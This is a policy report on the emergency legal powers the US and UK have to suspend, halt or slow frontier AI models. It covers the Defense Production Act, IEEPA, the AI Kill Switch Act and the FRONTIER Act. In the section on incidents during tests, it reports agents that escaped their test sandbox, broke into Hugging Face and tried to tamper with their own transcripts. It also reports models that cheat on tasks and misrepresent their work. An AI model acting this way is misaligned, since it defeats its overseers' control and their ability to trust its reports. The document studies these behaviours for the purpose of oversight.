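Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, but the order applies "super intelligence" to everything that US law already defines as AI. Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. The order covers the letters and reports that civil servants write, but exempts existing rules, contracts and grants.

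The accord deals with safety but binds nobody in law. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, its two pages describe four layers of control that frontier developers should have:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and companies make sure that their models do not hack other systems.
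2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The first layer covers training, which the June framework mostly does not address. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business practices, might bring a case against a company that advertised audits it never carried out. Such a case would be slow, and it is hard to show clearly that a company has broken a promise about what companies "should" do.

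### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that the government could get what it needed for the Korean War ahead of civilian customers. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it every few years, so anyone planning to rely on it should check the current expiry date.

The president need only find that an order is necessary or appropriate for national defence, and does not have to declare an emergency. The act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure and preparing for disasters. Presidents have delegated most of the powers to cabinet secretaries, so a single secretary can use them alone.

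Three of the powers could matter for AI. The government can demand information, as Commerce did with its survey. It can require a company to accept a government contract and put it ahead of other customers' orders. And it can decide who gets materials, services and facilities.

An allocation can take effect within days. On April 3, 2020, during the Covid pandemic, Trump told officials to keep scarce masks and gloves in the country. Four days later a Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) rule barred companies from exporting them without FEMA's approval.

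No court has decided whether any of this applies to AI training. De Mooy mentions the act as a way to force companies to hand over models for testing, and the government could probably use the information power to ask detailed questions about a training run. An order to supply the model itself is more doubtful, because Commerce's regulations let a company refuse a priority order for something it does not sell, which might include an internal research model. In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its models without limits on military use, but it chose another measure, so that use of the act remained untested.

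Using the act to stop a training run would stretch it further, since Congress wrote it to get things made. The government might try to do this by allocating the chips in a large data centre to defence work so that the developer could not train on them. That would be plausible if the military or CISA really needed the chips, for instance to search for software flaws during a wave of attacks. If the chips sat idle, a judge would probably treat the allocation as a ban on training and ask where Congress had authorized one. To control a product in the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't meet its needs in any other way.

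The act would help a willing company by protecting anyone who obeys an order from liability for contracts they break as a result. A developer that shut down a service on government orders would therefore not have to pay its customers damages. An unwilling company would face lighter criminal penalties than under export law, with a maximum of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison for a wilful violation. To put real pressure on it, the government would have to ask a court for an injunction.

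A less noticed part of the act could support a joint slowdown. Rival developers that agree to pause research risk breaking antitrust law, but the act gives them a defence if they pause under a government-sponsored voluntary agreement. The procedure includes public meetings and a finding by the attorney general that nothing less anticompetitive would work. FEMA did not conclude such an agreement on medical supplies until August 2020, about five months after the World Health Organization called Covid-19 a pandemic. The companies that signed the September accord have agreed to meet regularly on safety standards, and they could use those meetings to draft a voluntary agreement.

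### The emergency economic powers act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the statute behind most American sanctions, has stricter conditions for its use than the Defense Production Act. The president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. Dozens of these emergencies are in effect at any time, including one declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks, and a president might use one of them instead of declaring another. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it.

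Once an emergency exists, the president can block or prohibit transactions in any property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. An order can take effect as soon as the president signs it. Freezes on bank accounts usually do, because a warning would let the owner move the money. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

Action under IEEPA is not always fast, however. In August 2023 Biden used it to restrict American investment in Chinese companies working on AI, chips and quantum technology. His order left the details to a Treasury Department rule, and the restrictions took effect on January 2, 2025, 512 days after the order. The delay came from the way Biden used the power, since IEEPA does not require a comment period.

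IEEPA's reach over AI training depends mostly on whether the parties are foreign. A president could bar American cloud companies from training models for customers in China with fairly little legal risk. Stopping a Californian company from training its own model in Texas would be much harder. The government might argue that foreign spies are trying to steal the model and that foreign funds own some of the company's shares. Courts have read the statute's phrase "any interest" broadly when the government froze suspects' assets. But the statute also requires a threat from abroad, and the main danger in a takeoff would come from the American model.

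The statute also exempts personal communications and informational materials from the president's powers. On August 6, 2020, Trump used IEEPA against TikTok, and Commerce then prohibited American app stores from offering the app. A federal judge blocked the prohibition on September 27, hours before it was due to take effect, because it probably violated these exemptions. Anthropic's customer Legion LegalTech made a similar argument about Fable in June 2026. The argument would be less convincing for a training run, because no one communicates with the model until the company releases it.

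The Supreme Court's tariff decision of February 20, 2026, makes a bold use of IEEPA riskier. Trump had relied on the statute's power to "regulate" imports. The Court held, by six votes to three, that this did not include the power to impose tariffs, which no president had claimed under the statute in nearly 50 years. No president has used IEEPA to stop a domestic research programme either. But the statute expressly allows the president to prohibit transactions, so its text supports a ban better than it supports a tariff. An order to stop such a programme might therefore survive in court if the foreign connection were real.

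### How long an unlawful order can last

The tariffs also show how long the government can enforce an order before the courts finally reject it.

| Date | Event | Days since the first order |
|---|---|---|
| February 1, 2025 | Trump signs tariff orders on Canada, Mexico and China | 0 |
| February 4 | Tariffs on Chinese goods take effect | 3 |
| April 2 | Trump announces tariffs on most other countries | 60 |
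| May 28 | The Court of International Trade rules the tariffs unlawful | 116 |
| May 29 | An appeals court puts that ruling on hold | 117 |
| August 29 | The appeals court agrees that the tariffs are unlawful but leaves them in place for now | 209 |
| February 20, 2026 | The Supreme Court rules against the tariffs | 384 |
| February 24 | Customs officials stop collecting them | 388 |

The government lost in all three courts but still collected the tariffs for more than a year, which is longer than any of the three time budgets for a takeoff. Importers paid well over $100 billion in that time. Judges could tolerate the delay partly because the government can refund money.

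Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department moved much faster. On February 27, 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk". That label is meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage government systems, and it can shut a company out of defence contracts. The department sent formal notice on March 4. Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had relied on two statutes, and Congress had provided a different route for challenging action under each.

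Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked Trump's instruction and one of the two designations on March 26, which was 27 days after the announcement and 17 days after Anthropic sued. She found that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public, and she delayed her order by a week to allow an appeal. On April 8 an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. Its judges gave more weight to the military's control over its own AI suppliers during a war than to the mostly financial harm to one company. The administration was still in court over the designation in the summer, according to the Center for American Progress.

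A judge can act even faster. Trump signed his first ban on travellers from several mainly Muslim countries on January 27, 2017. One judge stopped deportations under it the next day, and another suspended most of it nationwide on February 3, a week after the signing. A court first suspended the workplace vaccination standard of 2021 after one day. The Supreme Court can also move quickly. In 1952, 55 days after President Truman seized the country's steel mills, it ruled that he had no power to do so.

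An order to stop training a frontier model would probably reach a judge within days, because the developer would have the money and lawyers to challenge it. To decide whether to suspend the order, the judge would consider who was likely to win and which side would suffer irreparable harm. The developer could argue that money can't restore a lost lead over its competitors. The government could respond that a dangerous model can't be recalled once it has copied itself or its successor. A judge who had to decide within a week, mostly on classified evidence, might well leave the order in force, as the appeals court in Washington did with the designation.

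If the judge did suspend the order, the suspension might apply only to the developer that sued. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that lower courts generally cannot block a president's policy for people who are not part of the case. If the order covered five developers and only one sued, it would stay in force for the other four, at least until they sued too. The developer that won could meanwhile resume training alone, which might be more dangerous than letting all five continue.

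These delays can help a government that faces a real emergency but has doubtful legal authority to act. A 27-day pause would last almost twice as long as the two-week budget, and officials could use the time to inspect the model or ask Congress for a proper statute. The same delays would also protect a president who acted in bad faith. If an unlawful order held back one developer for 27 days while a favoured rival kept going at ten times today's pace, the rival would gain about nine months of present-day progress, and a court could not undo that gain.

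## Writing emergency powers into law in advance

Congress could enact a standby power, which is an emergency power passed in advance that officials may use only when a defined event occurs. This would give officials clear authority over a dangerous model and limit what a president could do in bad faith. Agreeing on definitions, limits and appeals is slow, but legislators would do it before the emergency, when a six-month delay does less harm. During the emergency, officials would only have to establish that the event had occurred, complete an order and deliver it.

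Aviation and cyber regulators already work this way. Neither the United States nor Britain has such a law for AI models, though legislators in both countries have proposed one.

A standby power does not by itself shorten the time it takes to detect a problem and decide to act, which was 17 of the 42 days in the hypothetical case that began on March 1. Drafters can speed up detection by requiring companies to report certain events, and can speed up the decision by specifying in advance what evidence is enough to use the power.

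### Choices for the drafters

The trigger is the hardest part to write. If the law requires harm to have already happened, officials can prove it fairly easily but may act too late. If it requires only a risk of harm, they can act earlier, but companies can dispute their forecasts and dishonest officials can invent them. The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that the proposals California and Congress put forward in November 2026 all assume someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe.

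A measurable threshold is a possible compromise. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, suggests deciding in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company crossed the threshold, the government would encourage it to move resources into safer work. To apply the threshold, the government would need data from inside the companies, which a bill called the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act might provide. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the bill would direct CAISI to track how AI systems develop their successors on their own.

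The law must also name a decision-maker. A single official can act fastest, as the export-control letter of June 2026 showed, but may make a mistake that a second person would have caught. The law can add a check without slowing the order by letting one official sign it and requiring a board to ratify it later, as with TSA's pipeline orders.

The permitted actions should cover both the existing model and the one its developer is building. Gan separates the danger of having a model in use, which grows every month, from the danger of training a stronger one. A pause in training removes the training danger while it lasts, but the existing model can still cause harm. If the power covers only public access, the developer can carry on training.

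The rules on evidence, duration, appeal and renewal depend on one another. Weak evidence is easier to accept for an order that expires in a few weeks than for one that can last a year. If an appeal suspends the order, a company can keep a dangerous model running by going to court, but if the order stays in force during the appeal, a company that has done nothing wrong may lose time it can never recover. The renewal rule determines whether the order lapses or continues when officials do nothing.

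### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop running a model, cut off its users or shut it down. It would also let the Homeland Security secretary, acting through CISA's director, order a company to take such steps after a "covered incident".

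CISA would have 90 days after enactment to write the rules on shutdown ability. That looks optimistic, because an urgent rule with public comment takes about 128 days, and a tight deadline alone is not good cause for skipping public comment. CISA has also missed such deadlines before.

The secretary could issue orders without waiting for those rules, because the bill itself defines the companies and the incidents. The secretary could therefore order a shutdown soon after enactment, even though no rule yet required the company to be able to carry one out.

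The secretary must consult the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and must determine that one of four things has occurred:

- Someone or something has sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut the model down.
- The model has done something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The model has hidden an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
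- The model has pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The last two have no minimum level of harm. Chan and colleagues report that today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Under a literal reading of the bill, a model that cheats on a programming task might count as out of control. The main protection against overuse is that the secretary's response must be proportionate.

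But the trigger could also fail in a fast takeoff. In the March 1 case, the model does AI research because its developer wants it to, so no covered incident has occurred, however fast the model improves.

After receiving an order, the company must act as soon as practicable. It must preserve the model's weights and records, warn users and confirm that it has complied, and CISA then checks that it has. The company has 48 hours to petition the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary must decide within five days, and a petition not answered by then is treated as refused. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days of receiving it.

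The bill sets no expiry date for an order. A shutdown would continue until the secretary lifted it or a court cancelled it, and the secretary would never have to make a new finding to keep it in place. The bill requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline for it.

Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. A company with annual revenue of $36.5 billion might decide to pay that rather than obey, since it is a fifth of an average day's sales. Unlike the export-control statute, the bill has no criminal penalties, but the government could ask a court to enforce the order.

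Two smaller provisions would weaken the bill in an emergency. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which is longer than the entire two weeks available. And if a technical defect caused a violation, the company could escape liability by correcting the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This exemption is reasonable for a paperwork error but less so for a broken off switch.

### Incidents during tests and models kept inside

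All four kinds of incident count only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red teams attack a model to find its weaknesses. Without this exclusion, every successful test could count as an incident, and companies would have a reason to test less.

But the Hugging Face break-in began as a test. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had assigned about 1,200 agents to work on cyber evaluations in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. These actions are close to what the bill means by concealment and loss of control.

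*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) gives the break-in as one of two reasons for the bill, but it is unclear whether the bill would cover it. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the bill's exclusion for testing ended when the agents got out. OpenAI could reply that the work was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. An added sentence would settle the matter if it stated that the exclusion ends once a model reaches a system outside the test without permission.

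The office's other reason is that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Fable and Mythos. The bill probably would not have covered that case. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but nobody has reported that the model caused deaths, resisted a shutdown or pursued a goal of its own. The bill would not cover an obedient model that helps criminals until an incident fitted one of the four definitions.

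The second gap is models that outsiders never use. The law applies to a company only if it makes covered technology available to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The law would not cover a laboratory that builds ever stronger models but sells nothing.

A company that sells one model and keeps a better one for its own researchers is a harder case. The bill defines covered technology by the computing power used to develop it, which must cost more than $100 million at market prices. The better model would meet that test, and the company's public products would bring in enough revenue to meet the sales test. But the company could argue that the sales test applies to each model separately. CISA may update both definitions by rule, and the factors it must consider include national security and how companies deploy their models. It could probably write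 a rule that covers the better model, but it would be safer for Congress to add internal use to the bill's text.

### Blocking powers in the other bills

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a stronger emergency power, which would let the Commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. The power would cover any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not the company sells anything.

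The secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains as one that is present or impending. The risk must be of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Officials could act before any harm occurred, but they would have to connect rapid self-improvement to one of the listed dangers.

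The order comes in two stages:

1. The secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without warning if the danger is too close. It takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, where the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The secretary must rule within 30 days of the request.
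2. A final order needs a written finding of fact. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only on a new finding.

A model could therefore stay suspended for 135 days over one danger before the secretary had to make a new finding. By default, the order also covers modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by renaming the model. Violations can bring fines of $10 million a day and, if wilful, up to ten years in prison.

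The section would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so a president could no longer use the Defense Production Act for that purpose. Officials might get around this by giving another reason, such as foreign espionage, but a court could examine whether it was the real one.

Trahan has since revised the bill, so some of these details may have changed. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add provisions on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in. Like Lieu's bill, the July version exempts some behaviour during evaluations from mandatory incident reporting, but its emergency power has no such exemption.

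The MONITOR Act would instead create what Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing system. A model would stay off the market until officials approved it, so the government would not have to rush out an order to stop its release. A requirement tied to release does less to constrain a developer that is content to keep its model in-house.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The act is the only one of the bills that directly addresses the cause of a fast takeoff. The Commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after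 18 months. Until then, the secretary might have the power to stop a model but few evaluators to advise on when to do so.

Anthropic's draft would give the government less freedom. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, with the same figures of $1 billion and 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a danger to Commerce. The companies could pay these evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results. According to The Next Web, the government would then have to convince a court before it could block the model.

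A court hearing does not have to take long. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the Treasury secretary place a failing financial company in receivership. If the company objects, a judge has 24 hours to decide, and the receivership goes ahead automatically if the judge does not rule in time. Regulators did not use this power in its first 15 years, so nobody knows how well a judge could review a case in a day. But an AI bill could copy the deadline and have a judge examine the evidence before a shutdown rather than weeks afterwards.

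Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than the company's draft in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He would let the government block risky training and place evaluators inside the laboratories. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. The wait would be automatic, so officials would not have to prove an emergency each time. It would slow a takeoff most near the end, when software quality might otherwise double in two weeks.

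### Last-resort shutdowns in Britain

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), which would have allowed regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them. Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, signed the amendment.

The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise computer networks, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The amendment would have required a report to Parliament within seven days of a shutdown. If ministers had stepped in because an operator had broken the rules, the operator could have asked the High Court to cancel the ministers' requirements or award compensation. Lieu's bill and the FRONTIER Act's emergency section do not provide for compensation.

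The amendment would also not have covered internal models, because it applied only to AI systems available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services. It could not have stopped a model running in an American data centre, even if British customers used that model over the internet.

The Commons passed the bill on June 16 after voting on three other amendments but not on Sobel's, according to a summary on the MP Valerie Vaz's website. The bill still gives ministers powers to issue directions in the interests of national security. The UK government's *Power to direct regulators* explains one of these powers, which lets a minister tell a regulator, such as Ofcom for communications, to take stated steps by a deadline. The direction must be necessary and proportionate.

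The paper's examples are modest, such as updating guidance or gathering information. Directing a regulator also adds a step, because the regulator must then act on companies. Even after royal assent, ministers will need further legislation before they can use the power. A separate power in the bill lets ministers direct regulated companies themselves. A minister might use it against a data centre operator if a threat to the operator's systems endangered national security, but the power is not designed for AI models.

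| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act (July version) | Sobel's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | Compromised networks and a catastrophic risk |
| Decision-maker | Homeland Security secretary | Commerce secretary | Secretary of State |
| Initial evidence | Determination after consulting two officials | Preliminary determination | Reasonable grounds to believe |
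| Models never offered to outsiders | Doubtful | Covered | Not covered |
| Duration | No limit | 45 days, then 90 at a time | No limit in the text |
| Court review | At once | After a final order, except for constitutional claims | Depends on the type of action |

### Rules for slowing down

An emergency order can stop a model, but the government then needs a policy for what the company may do next. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options. Gan lists what a regulator would have to observe to enforce each one:

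| Option | Example | What inspectors must check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power serves outside customers | That none of it trains or improves models |
| Minimum shares | 70 percent for customers, 25 percent for published safety research | How the company classifies its computing, and what it publishes |
| Older models only | AI research may use only models at least nine months old | Which models the researchers use |
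| Risk limit | At most a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

The AI Futures Project would start with the pause because the pause needs the least preparation. It thinks the government could already require a pause, though it accepts that some of its proposals may need an act of Congress. The claim that the government could act now is more convincing technically than legally, because no existing federal power clearly covers a company's own research.

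The nine-month rule is unusually well suited to being enacted early. It would slow a takeoff substantially, but a company would lose little by using an older model if AI sped up research only slightly. People who doubt that a fast takeoff will happen therefore have less reason to oppose the rule.

Slowing American companies could let China catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead is four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. If that is right, the 135 days of a FRONTIER order would use up more than a third of the year.

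### The case against standby powers

A government could use a standby power to help companies it favours. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism might let officials slow research at every company except one. The Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic is a reason to take that warning seriously. Under the July FRONTIER Act, ordinary court review would be unavailable for up to 45 days, and the secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones. If AI research were moving at ten times today's pace, a favoured company could gain about 15 months of present-day progress in 45 days.

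Officials can also make honest mistakes, such as misreading a test result or shutting down a model that a hospital depends on. The Kill Switch Act would direct CISA to consider the danger to critical infrastructure and whether to require milder steps, like slowing a model or switching to an earlier version.

Critics also worry that large companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The objection has some force against a licensing system that only rich companies can afford, but less against an emergency power that would mostly affect the richest ones.

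Emergency powers tend to outlast their emergencies. When Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, four emergencies were still in force, one of them declared during the banking crisis of 1933. The act did not solve the problem. Presidents renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades. In 2019 Congress voted to end Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him.

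Expiry dates work better, though slowly. The PATRIOT Act's power to demand business records was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept extending it until it lapsed in March 2020. An expiry date ends a power unless a majority votes to keep it, whereas ending an emergency under the National Emergencies Act takes a majority large enough to override a veto. An AI statute could put expiry dates on individual orders by letting the executive act alone for 45 days and requiring a vote of Congress for anything beyond, say, six months. None of the American texts described here goes that far.

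Officials may avoid using a law that contains strict safeguards. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 gives ministers wide emergency powers, but their regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them. During the pandemic, ministers used a public-health law from 1984 instead. The first lockdown rules in England took effect on March 26, 2020, and the Commons did not vote on them until May 4, 39 days later. The FRONTIER Act's ban on using other laws for the same purpose is therefore one of its most important safeguards. Without it, a president could avoid the hearing and the deadlines by sending another export-control letter.

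Favouritism is easier to detect under simple rules. The AI Futures Project prefers risk assessments in principle, but admits that they depend on judgment and that bias would be hard to prove. A minimum share of computing power applies equally to every company, and an auditor can measure it. This is a good reason to use numerical limits in the first version of any such law, even if they match the danger less closely.

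The Fable case is the best reply to the critics' general objection, because it shows that the government may still intervene in AI companies when emergency laws leave AI out. Officials who lacked a suitable emergency power used one that Congress had written for another purpose, without publishing their reasons or holding a hearing.

### What else has to be ready

A statute would save little time if officials had to begin preparing on the day they wanted to use it. At least five things need to exist by then:

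- **A working off switch.** The company must be able to stop public access, internal use and training separately, without destroying the weights and records that investigators need. Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours because it controlled access centrally. Stopping thousands of internal research jobs without damaging unrelated work may be harder, and the models themselves should not be able to interfere.
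- **Named contacts.** Each developer and large cloud provider needs someone who can receive an order at any hour and has the authority to carry it out. Sobel's amendment would have required secure communication channels between ministers and data centres, which would matter if the emergency involved an attack on ordinary networks.
- **Drafted orders.** The FRONTIER Act says what an order must contain, including the model, the danger, the restrictions, the timetable and the conditions for lifting it. Lawyers could prepare versions for several kinds of emergency and leave only the facts blank.
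- **Trained staff.** In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the argument is that a review requirement binds only as far as CAISI has the people and tools to carry it out. With roughly five frontier laboratories, it adds, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The AI Futures Project suggests vetting individual auditors and agreeing on their access in advance.
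- **Exercises.** Sobel's amendment would have made data centres practise receiving and carrying out a shutdown order. The AI Futures Project also wants companies and the government to run trials of its slowdown rules, starting with a requirement to spend 5 to 20 percent of computing power on safety research. A useful drill would switch off a real internal model without warning most of the staff, and measure how long it took and what else stopped working.

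Officials could start on much of this before Congress passes anything, because companies can voluntarily name contacts, hold drills and accept auditors. Bank failures suggest that practice matters. On March 10, 2023, California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation took control the same day. The corporation had handled hundreds of failed banks since 2008, but no government has yet run an emergency shutdown of a model inside a laboratory.

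## What could be in force after two weeks, three months and one year

A government that noticed a fast takeoff would probably want several measures at once. It might suspend a publicly available model, stop the model's developer from training a successor, patch government computers and demand information from rival developers. Some of these measures could be in force within a week, while others would take most of a year even if Congress hurried.

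### Eight measures

The table lists the quickest legal route that American law offers for each of eight measures.

| Measure | Existing US power | Fastest instrument | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a hosted model | Export controls, if foreigners can use the model (disputed) | "Is informed" letter | Commerce, then the developer and its cloud hosts |
| Halt an internal training run | None that clearly applies | Emergency statute, then an order | Congress, a cabinet secretary, the developer |
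| Patch federal networks | CISA's power over civilian agencies | Emergency directive | CISA, then each agency |
| Patch private infrastructure | Only in some sectors, such as pipelines, railways and the power grid | Security directive or emergency order | The sector's regulator, then operators |
| Make AI developers report incidents | Defense Production Act, if Congress has kept it in force; state laws | Mandatory survey | Commerce, then developers |
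| Set security standards for model weights | None that covers every developer | Clause in federal contracts | The president, purchasing agencies, developers that sell to them |
| Make cloud providers check customers | Emergency economic powers, for foreign customers | Interim final rule | Commerce, then cloud companies |
| License frontier models | None | Statute, then a rule | Congress, a regulator, developers |

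The next table estimates how long each route would take, in days from the triggering event. The estimates include time for detection and decision. This is four days for events that outsiders can see, such as a dangerous public model or a software flaw, which is one more than Commerce took in the Fable case. It is 17 days for events inside a laboratory, as in the hypothetical case that began on March 1. The table counts three months as 92 days.

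| Measure | In force (estimate) | Real compliance (estimate) | Two weeks | Three months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a hosted model | Day 5 | Day 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Halt an internal training run | Day 32 to 60, if Congress agrees | Day 38 to 66 | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| Patch federal networks | Day 5 | Day 6 for most systems, after day 50 for the last | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
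| Patch private infrastructure | Day 19 in regulated sectors | About day 50 there, no date elsewhere | No | Partly | Partly |
| Make AI developers report incidents | Day 19 | Day 33 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Set security standards for weights | Day 60 for contractors | About day 180 for basic protection | No | No | Partly |
| Make cloud providers check customers | Day 40 | Day 100 | No | Just misses | Yes |
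| License frontier models | Day 334 | Day 376 | No | No | Borderline |

The range for halting a training run assumes that Congress passes a short statute in two to six weeks, as it has done in past crises. An official then needs a day to issue the order, and the company needs six days to carry it out. If the political parties disagree, there is no predictable date. A president could try an immediate order on doubtful legal authority, which might stay in force for a few weeks before a judge blocked it.

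One such authority is section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934. After declaring a national emergency, the president can use it to close or seize certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, which arguably include most servers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* calls such a use unprecedented and unlikely.

For private infrastructure, the estimate uses day 19 because TSA took 19 days to issue its first pipeline directive after the Colonial attack. It adds a month because operators often cannot restart control systems at will. The energy secretary has a similar power over the electricity grid once the president declares a grid security emergency. But no federal official can order every private company to install an update, so many hospitals and water utilities would get only advice.

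Commerce could send AI developers a survey within two days of deciding to, and under the estimate they would have two weeks to answer. A survey is weaker than a reporting law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, past surveys of this kind covered an industry at a single point in time, so Commerce might have to keep sending new ones.

Securing a model's weights is slow mainly because of the engineering. A company can cut the number of employees with access in a few days, but new hardware and separate networks take months or years. The legal side is also difficult. The Institute for Law & AI thinks courts would probably let a president put AI safety conditions into federal contracts. That may be optimistic, since several appeals courts blocked President Biden's vaccination requirement for contractors, which relied on the same statute. A company could also avoid the conditions by giving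 up its government business.

Existing rules require less security for model weights than a takeoff would demand. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, summarises them. California makes large developers publish and follow their security practices, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, calls for protection against criminals and insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems. Neither requires security strong enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

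Commerce could require cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities sooner than it could put most rules in force, because its unfinished proposal of January 2024 already included this requirement. The estimate allows ten days to update the text, ten for White House review, three for publication and 60 for companies to set up the checks. The government would learn who was renting computers from abroad, but the checks would not cover an American developer using its own.

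### A public model and a licensing system, day by day

In the fast example, a company releases a model on March 1, and it turns out to write working cyberattacks for anyone who phrases the request cleverly.

| Stage | Days (estimate) | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: an outside tester reports the problem | 2 | March 3 |
| Decision: government testers repeat the result and officials agree to act | 2 | March 5 |
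| Drafting: lawyers adapt an earlier export-control letter | 1 | March 6 |
| Legal waiting period | 0 | March 6 |
| Carrying out: the developer and its cloud hosts end access | 1 | March 7 |
| **Total** | **6** | |

The order takes effect on March 6 and the company complies a day later, with eight days of the two weeks left. If the company refused and the government needed an injunction, getting one might take another week, which would still leave a day. But if the tester took 12 days to find the problem instead of two, the total would be 16 days and the order would come too late.

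The slow example is a licensing system, which would require Congress to pass a new statute. The Trump administration reportedly considered making its reviews of new models mandatory but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

| Stage | Days (estimate) | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 12 | March 13 |
| Decision to seek a statute | 5 | March 18 |
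| Congress passes the statute | 69 | May 26 |
| The regulator hires its core staff | 90 | August 24 |
| Major rule, with public comment | 158 | January 29 |
| The regulator tests the first models and decides | 42 | March 12 |
| **Total** | **376** | |

The 69 days is how long Congress took to create the Transportation Security Administration in 2001, and 90 days is a normal time for federal hiring. The last stage allows 20 working days for testers' access, as the EU's code recommends, and two weeks for a decision.

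This schedule misses the one-year budget by 11 days, which is well within the error of the estimates. If CAISI's present staff could write the rule without waiting for new colleagues, the first decisions could come on December 12. But the schedule assumes that Congress agrees in ten weeks, that nobody wins a court order against the rule and that the technology doesn't change so much that the regulator has to propose the rule again. At ten times today's pace, developers would make more than four years of present-day progress during the 158 days of rulemaking alone.

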